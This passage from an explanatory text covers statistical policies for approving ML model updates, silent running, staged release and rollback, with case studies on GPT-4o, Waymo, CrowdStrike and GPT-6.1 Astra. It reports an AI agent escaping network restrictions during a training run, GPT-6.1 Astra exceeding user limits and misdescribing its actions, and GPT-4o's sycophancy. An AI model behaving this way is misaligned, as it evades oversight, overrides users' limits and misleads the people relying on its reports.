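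The factory can compare a candidate with every approved version by keeping the old weights and running all the versions on the same new scenes. This takes computing time but no extra filming, unless the older versions behave very differently from the candidate. For example, after a year of retraining, the candidate may differ from the first version on 2.5% of the scenes and from the last on only 1%. For a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the sample-size formula used earlier for a single update then gives about 38,600 scenes for the comparison with the first version and 15,500 for the comparison with the last.

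### Error budgets

Even a careful test sometimes approves a bad version, so a long enough series of tests will approve several. BAC ("bad approval count") limits the expected number of these approvals. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so the count includes bio-creep.

BAC adds up the error rates of the tests it runs on candidates over a moving window of 15 rounds and keeps the sum within an error budget, which was 0.2 in the simulations. Once a test leaves the window, its error rate no longer counts toward the sum. A test with an error rate of 1% adds at most 0.01 to the expected number of bad approvals, so the expected number in any window is at most 0.2.

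Comparing a candidate with several versions uses no more of the budget than comparing it with one. BAC runs the tests in order from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. A candidate that is unacceptable compared with version 3 can be approved only if it passes the test against version 3, and the chance of that is already limited. BAC can also check a candidate several times as data come in, up to a set waiting time, if it divides the error rate among the checks.

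An error budget makes each test stricter. If the factory divides a budget of 0.2 equally among 15 updates, each test gets an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%. When 1% of scenes flip and the margin is 0.2 percentage points, the number of scenes needed for 80% power rises from about 15,500 to 23,400. If the engineers stay with 15,500 scenes, a version as safe as its predecessor passes only about 61% of the time.

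A longer window makes the tests even stricter. Suppose the factory wants the limit of 0.2 to hold indefinitely and lets each update use half of what remains. The first update gets an error rate of 10%, but the tenth gets 0.02% and would need about 48,000 scenes. Later updates have almost no chance of approval, even if they are good.

BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", lets a developer earn more budget. When a version proves better than the last benchmark, with no margin allowed, it becomes the new benchmark. The policy then enforces

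expected bad approvals / (1 + expected new benchmarks) ≤ 0.2

within the window, and applies a similar limit to versions wrongly named as benchmarks. With no new benchmark, the limit is 0.2 bad approvals, as in BAC. With four, it is a whole one. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks and not approvals because approvals are easy to inflate. A developer could switch back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other, and collect an approval every time.

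Earned budget suits products where average performance matters most and occasional setbacks are tolerable, but it is harder to justify for grave hazards. The factory's engineers might earn budget by proving on four occasions that a new version brakes less often for shadows. They shouldn't be able to spend it on a greater chance of approving a version that misses people, so each grave hazard needs its own budget.

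### The price of caution

Both policies also delay good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained a simple model each round on a growing dataset. Every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, but some took longer to get there. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 0.922 under Blind, 0.840 under Reset and 0.825 under BAC and BABR. If a factory had 10,000 close encounters during such a period, the model would miss 150 more people under BAC than under Reset.

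In a fourth simulation, every candidate was 4% better on both measures than the version in use. A policy that was slow to approve updates couldn't catch up by waiting for a larger improvement, because each candidate was built on the current version. The averages were 0.790 for Blind, 0.771 for Reset, 0.757 for BABR and 0.753 for BAC. The preprint reports an average difference of 4% between the final versions under BABR and Reset, but both end at 0.80 in its table, so the size of the lasting loss is unclear.

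Feng and colleagues conclude that the policies prevent bio-creep without sacrificing many good updates, at least in the settings they tried. The simulated models started with sensitivities of about 0.6 to 0.8, whereas the factory's vehicle misses only one person in a hundred. A margin of 0.05 on people at close range would allow that vehicle to miss six times as many. The simulations show convincingly which policies fail, but they are less informative about how long a budget would delay updates where the margins are tiny and failures rare. At 200 demands a day, the factory would take almost four months to collect 23,400 demands in service, so it couldn't approve monthly updates on service data alone.

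They also consider only software whose predictions don't change the outcomes used to judge it. No fully automatic policy they studied both controls errors permanently and approves updates quickly, so they suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### When the population changes

The guarantees of BAC and BABR depend on a stable population. *Reset* and *Baseline* have the same weakness, since a test on this month's data is informative about next month only if the two months are alike. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) states that policies of this kind control the error rate only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution.

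Feng and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating performance that rose and fell in waves. On average, every candidate was worse than the version in use. When all versions rose and fell together, their ranking stayed the same and BAC made hardly any mistakes. When the candidates peaked as the current version reached its lowest point, BAC wrongly approved an average of 0.8 updates. At the end of the simulation, its approved version had a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the first version.

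A similar problem could arise in a factory with large windows if the version in use does best in winter light and a candidate does best in summer light. The candidate would win every comparison in June and replace a version that would have been better for most of the year. Feng and colleagues recommend tracking all proposed versions over time and checking that their ranking is stable. If it isn't, the engineers could require candidates to pass separately on scenes from each season. They would then no longer need to assume a stable population when running the test, but they would still need to assume it when choosing the scenes. Only monitoring after approval can detect changes nobody has seen before.

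### A test set that several versions share

BAC and BABR test each candidate only on data collected after the developer proposed it, so the candidate can't have been trained on that data. Collecting a fresh test set for every update is often impractical when updates are minor or follow each other quickly, according to FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, a joint project with the University of California, San Francisco. The project has worked on approving updates with one central test set.

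If engineers use the same scenes to choose the best of ten candidates and to report its miss rate, it looks safer than it is, and a long series of updates makes this bias larger. Suppose the factory retrains 50 times, every version has a true miss rate of 1.0%, and the engineers test them all on the same 10,000 close-range scenes. By Jordan's formula, the measured rates vary between versions with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. If the engineers adopt a new version whenever its measured rate is the lowest so far, the recorded miss rate falls to about 0.84% after 50 attempts. This apparent gain of 0.16 points is due entirely to chance, yet it is almost as large as the daytime margin.

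The bias can grow faster if the engineers use each result to design the next version. They may notice that the network got three more scenes right after a change in brightness, keep that change, and add another that gained two more. After many rounds, they have tuned the network to chance features of these particular scenes.

The simplest protection is to reveal less about the test results. A separate team could hold the test set and tell the engineers only whether a version passed. The *Ladder*, a method by Blum and Hardt (2015) for machine-learning competitions, reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Engineers then can't learn from small chance differences. But they also can't watch the scenes whose results flipped, so they need a second set of scenes for diagnosis.

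Pass-or-fail answers also make it possible to calculate how long a test set lasts. The engineers can have only one first candidate, but its result may lead them to either of two second candidates. The two results so far may lead to any of four third candidates, and so on. Over ten updates there are at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

candidates that they could ever submit. If the team holding the test set divides an error rate of 5% by 1,023, the chance of approving even one unacceptable version in the whole series stays below 5%, however cleverly the engineers use the results. With 1% flips and a margin of 0.2 points, this takes about 56,000 scenes. Ten separate test sets of 15,500 would take 155,000 and give a weaker guarantee, since each of the ten tests could go wrong 5% of the time. If the team instead reported scores to the nearest hundredth of a point, the number of possible candidates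 would be far too large for this calculation to help.

Dividing the error rate equally is stricter than necessary, because successive versions are similar and tend to pass or fail together. In a paper from the FDA project, Feng, Pennello and others (2022) account for this similarity and pass on the unused error allowance when a version succeeds. In their experiments, their method approved substantially more good updates while keeping errors under control.

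Even a well-guarded test set becomes outdated. The factory buys new racks, the workers get new jackets, and a later version may use a thermal camera when the old scenes include no thermal images. The engineers can replace the oldest tenth of the scenes every few months. They then have to run every approved version on the new scenes, because a miss rate of 0.9% on this year's set can't be compared with 1.0% on last year's.

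## Releasing in stages, watching and rolling back

When a new version gets approval, the factory's engineers know how it performs only from recordings, simulations and trials with dummies. They therefore start with silent running, in which the new version processes live images but controls nothing. They then release it in stages, first to a few vehicles and then to more, widening the release only while the results stay within limits set beforehand.

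### Silent running

During silent running, each carrier's computer sends every camera image to both networks. The old version controls the brakes, and the software logs what the new one would have done. Each demand gives a pair of results, as in the recorded tests, but these results reflect the floor's current lamps, jackets and mix of easy and hard scenes. The engineers only have to label the cases where the versions disagree.

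At 200 demands a day, 20 days yield 4,000 pairs. If 1% of them flip, that is enough to rule out a loss of about 0.4 percentage points, according to the sample-size formula used for the recorded scenes. Collecting the 15,500 pairs needed for a margin of 0.2 points would take 78 days.

The second network also uses computing power. If it slows the old version from ten images a second to eight, the trial makes the carrier less safe, so the engineers should first measure any slowdown with the carrier parked.

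Like a replayed recording, silent running can't show the consequences of the new version's decisions, because the old version controls the vehicle and workers respond only to its behaviour. The old version isn't used at night, so someone would have to drive the carriers by hand to run the new version silently on the night shift.

When a language model works through a task in many steps, a log of the old version stops being useful as soon as the new version chooses a different action, and testers have to simulate the rest. OpenAI did something similar when it simulated its internal programming tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

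### Limits for each stage

The factory has 20 carriers. Missed people are too rare to count in a short trial, so the engineers also count close stops, which leave less than half a metre between the vehicle and the person. The old version makes one in every 50 demands. (These figures are invented.)

| Stage | Carriers the new version controls | Demands | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
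| Silent running | None | 4,000 in 20 days | The engineers can rule out a loss of 0.4 points in people detected |
| Limited release | 2, both in one corridor | 500 in 25 days | Fewer than 18 close stops (10 expected) |
| Widening | 10 | 2,000 in 20 days | Fewer than 55 close stops (40 expected) |
| Full release | 20 | 200 a day | None, but the engineers keep counting |

The stop conditions in the hazard table also apply at every stage.

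If the old version misses one person in 1,000 demands, the limited release would produce half a miss on average. A version twice as bad would complete the release without a miss 37% of the time. Close stops are twenty times as common as misses, and the limit of 18 would catch a doubling in their rate about 70% of the time. However, close stops are a good substitute for misses only if they become more frequent when misses do. A version that either brakes early or doesn't react at all could make fewer close stops and hit more people.

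A bright, quiet corridor is the safest place to start, but good results there are weak evidence of how the retrained model will perform among the dim racks.

### What a small release can detect

Online services face the same problem with much larger numbers. Suppose a chatbot's old version causes one serious incident per 10,000 sessions, where a session is one conversation. If the operator gives the new version 20,000 sessions and the rate hasn't changed, the expected number of incidents, *μ*, is 2. The chance of exactly *k* incidents is

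e^(−*μ*) *μ*ᵏ / *k*!

If the incident rate has not changed, an alarm set at 6 incidents goes off 1.7% of the time. If the rate has doubled, *μ* is 4, and the alarm goes off only 21% of the time. The table shows how more sessions improve detection when the operator keeps the false-alarm rate below 2%.

| Sessions | Incidents expected at the old rate | Alarm at | False alarm | Catches a doubled rate | Catches a tripled rate |
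|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 18 | 1.4% | 70% | 99% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 31 | 1.3% | 94% | over 99% |

With 20,000 sessions, the operator would almost certainly notice a tenfold increase in the incident rate but would miss a doubling about four times out of five. A limited release that raises no alarm is therefore good evidence against a disaster but not against a moderate loss of safety. Running ten times as many sessions would catch most doublings, but it would also expose ten times as many people. If the rate has doubled, the larger trial causes 20 extra incidents instead of 2.

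The operator can also accept more false alarms. An alarm set at 4 incidents in 20,000 sessions goes off 14% of the time when the incident rate hasn't changed and 57% of the time when it has doubled. This may well be the better setting if a false alarm causes a few days' delay and a missed increase leads to injuries.

These figures assume that the operator knows the old rate exactly. That rate can change from week to week, so a fairer comparison uses sessions the old version handles on the same days. It also assigns users to the two versions at random, because volunteers may be more forgiving or adventurous than other users. If each version gets 200,000 sessions, uncertainty about the old rate cuts the chance of detecting a doubling from 94% to about two-thirds. Most of that loss disappears if the old version keeps 90% of the traffic.

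### Looking at the results every day

No operator will wait for 200,000 sessions before looking at the first results, but each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If the operator restarts the count every 20,000 sessions and sets the alarm at 6 each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten looks is 1 − 0.9834¹⁰, or 15%.

Sequential tests allow the operator to look at any time. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares how probable the incidents so far would be at the doubled rate and at the old one. After *k* incidents in *n* sessions, the ratio is

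*L* = 2ᵏ × e^(−*n*/10,000).

Each incident doubles *L*, and every 6,900 sessions without an incident halve it. The operator could stop the release when *L* reaches 50 and widen the release when *L* falls to 1/20. For a version as safe as the old one, *L* averages 1 however long the trial runs, so the chance that *L* ever reaches 50 is at most 1 in 50. By the same reasoning, a version with the doubled rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the wider release.

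Six incidents in the first 2,000 sessions give *L* = 52 and stop the release immediately. If there are no incidents, the operator can widen the release after 30,000 sessions. On average, the test reaches a decision after roughly 100,000 sessions, about half as many as the fixed test with similar error rates. It takes longest when the new version's incident rate is around 1.4 times the old one's, and it lets such a version through more often than not. The operator should therefore set a maximum trial length and decide in advance what happens if the test hasn't reached a decision by then.

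If users take a week to report an incident, the past week always appears to have had fewer incidents than it did and *L* falls too soon, so the operator should leave out sessions from that week.

Someone, or some software, must also act on an alarm. During an OpenAI training run on September 20, 2026, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. The factory can avoid such a delay by letting the software switch a carrier back or park it without waiting for a decision.

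### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o went through several kinds of review, including a small trial with real users. The company tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them in one model. In this update, the adjustments included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning shifts a model towards answers that earn higher rewards, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

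The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

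OpenAI went ahead with the release because its quantitative results were good, despite its testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, two days of monitoring had made clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

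A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and the update had trained the model partly to produce answers that users liked. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The update also reached all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users before the two days of monitoring began. Even a slower release might have revealed little, because bad advice can take weeks to do harm.

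The hazard analysis was the step most likely to catch the fault. If the change record had listed the new reward, a reviewer could have asked what might go wrong when a model is rewarded for approval. One obvious answer is that it will agree with a user who is about to do something dangerous. Engineers could then have written a few hundred conversations in which users announce such plans, and run both versions on them. They would have had to test the model with all the changes combined, since each change had looked harmless alone. This test is easier to think of in hindsight, but OpenAI's staff had already identified the risk and lacked only a test for it.

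OpenAI changed its rules afterwards. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Waymo and the school buses

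In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. In its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release.

The taxis already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the taxi drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this before. As with the factory's unedited braking software, an impact analysis would have had to identify which other functions used the new predictions.

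Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first known case, which the company identified later, occurred on September 22. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles, again in steps. It knew of twelve police citations over about seven weeks and no collisions.

A limited release that relied on citations would have been very slow to reveal this fault. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A trial with 1% of that mileage would have taken more than a year to produce its first citation. Encounters with school buses are a much better measure than miles. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief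 as saying that the vehicles handle thousands of these encounters a week, which implies roughly one citation per thousand encounters or fewer. Engineers can simulate several thousand bus stops in far less time than a fleet needs to drive a million miles. Silent running in July would meet very few school buses because schools are closed.

The August release may not explain every case, because some of the nine passings that Atlanta's schools recorded between May 2025 and January 2026 may have happened before it. Cases also continued after the fix. By January, Austin's schools had documented 23 passings, some of them after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one from January 12. The taxi stopped and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this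 was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Human error contributed to this case, so better prediction of other road users might not have prevented it.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after its completion. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the fix failed, because the period after the fix was several times as long as the period before it, and more incidents could have occurred even at a lower rate. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, but schools close for much of the summer, so its vehicles probably encountered fewer school buses. Evaluating either side's claim requires the number of school-bus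 encounters before and after the fix.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside Windows computers. The company released new program code, including machine-learning models, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two releases behind. It did not stage the release of small files describing new kinds of attack, or let customers delay them, because they were configuration data and the company wanted to respond quickly. CrowdStrike promised a staged release for these files in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), after one of them had crashed about 8.5 million computers (Microsoft's count, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*).

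The file's definition called for 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. In the tests, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the program never needed to read a 21st value. Four files of the same type, released in March and April, also used the wildcard and worked. On July 19, a new file required a specific value in that field. The program looked for a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a checking tool had approved the file because the tool also expected 21 inputs.

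CrowdStrike had relied partly on the earlier successful releases, but none of them had used the 21st field, so they were no evidence about a file that did. Similarly, months of driving past people in vests are weak evidence about driving past people without them.

A limited release would have worked extremely well here, because the fault crashed essentially every computer that loaded and used the file, whereas the Waymo fault appeared in perhaps one encounter in a thousand. Releasing the file to a hundred computers would have revealed the fault within a few minutes. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company now sends each file to a small group first, then to successively larger ones, waiting between steps to collect data.

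CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this protected only computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed again whenever they restarted, so someone had to repair them by hand. It took ten days to bring about 99% of the Windows installations back online.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The safest time to reverse an update is before its release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled in late September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests found that the new version was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately.

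The two changes may be related. A model that gives up less easily will also try harder to get past obstacles, including limits that a user has set on purpose. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. Jain also said that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original press report did not identify the evaluations.

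In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI gave good average results more weight than a warning about behaviour. This time it acted on the warning, perhaps partly because the warning came with measurements. The size of the two losses and the margin OpenAI allowed are not public, so outsiders can't judge how strict the decision was. Users gave up relatively little because GPT-6 Astra stayed in service.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claims about the model's efficiency, documents and score on a benchmark of professional work, but gives no new results on scope or honesty. A better score for finished work cannot replace those results, because GPT-6.1 had also improved at finishing tasks.

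### Rollback as a change of its own

Rolling back can introduce hazards even though people know the old version, because every positive flip of the update becomes a negative flip of the rollback. If the new version had learned to detect workers who crouch beside racks, the vehicle will miss them again. The rollback also removes any security fixes that arrived in the same release. Waymo kept its August release in service and repaired it, which preserved the release's other changes but left vehicles driving with the fault for some weeks.

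The engineers can compare the two courses roughly:

extra misses from waiting = (new miss rate − old miss rate) × demands until the repair is ready.

Suppose the new version misses 3 people in 1,000 and the old one misses 1 in 1,000. If a repair takes 30 days and the carriers encounter 6,000 people in that time, keeping the new version would cause 0.002 × 6,000 = 12 extra misses. If the engineers expect the rollback itself to cause three extra misses, they should roll back. If the repair takes two days, waiting would cause 0.8 extra misses, so they might do better to keep the new version and run the carriers at walking pace until the repair is ready.

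One risk of a rollback is that people have adapted to the new version. After two months, workers may step out in front of a carrier at the dim racks because it now stops there, which the old version may not do. Their habits will change back more slowly than the software, so the factory should brief every shift before the rollback and, if possible, slow the carriers near the racks for a few weeks.

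Settings and stored data can also fail to match the old version. Suppose the engineers lowered the braking threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 to suit the new version's scores. If they restore the old weights but not the old threshold, the vehicle runs an untested combination and may brake for shadows in a convoy. Maps or logs that the new version wrote may have a field the old software can't read. Memories that a chatbot saved while running the new version can affect its conversations after the rollback. Engineers should therefore store the weights, thresholds and surrounding software as one package and restore them together.

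A quick fix to the new version also needs testing. OpenAI reduced the harm by changing the system prompt on Sunday night, before the full rollback, but a single line that Anthropic added to a prompt made its model worse.

Engineers can't always return to the old version. A supplier may have shut down a model that the company used over the internet, or the factory's new cameras may produce images that the old network can't process. The old version may also lack approval for current conditions. For example, if the new version fails during the night shift and the old one was trained only on daytime images, the engineers should park the carriers rather than let the old network control the brakes.

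They can find most of these problems by rehearsing. Before the limited release, they install the new version on one carrier, let it run for a day, switch back, and repeat the old version's basic braking tests. CrowdStrike added rollback tests to its procedures after the July failure. The factory should repeat the rehearsal whenever the cameras, the data formats or the surrounding software change. It should also be able to stop every carrier without relying on either network.
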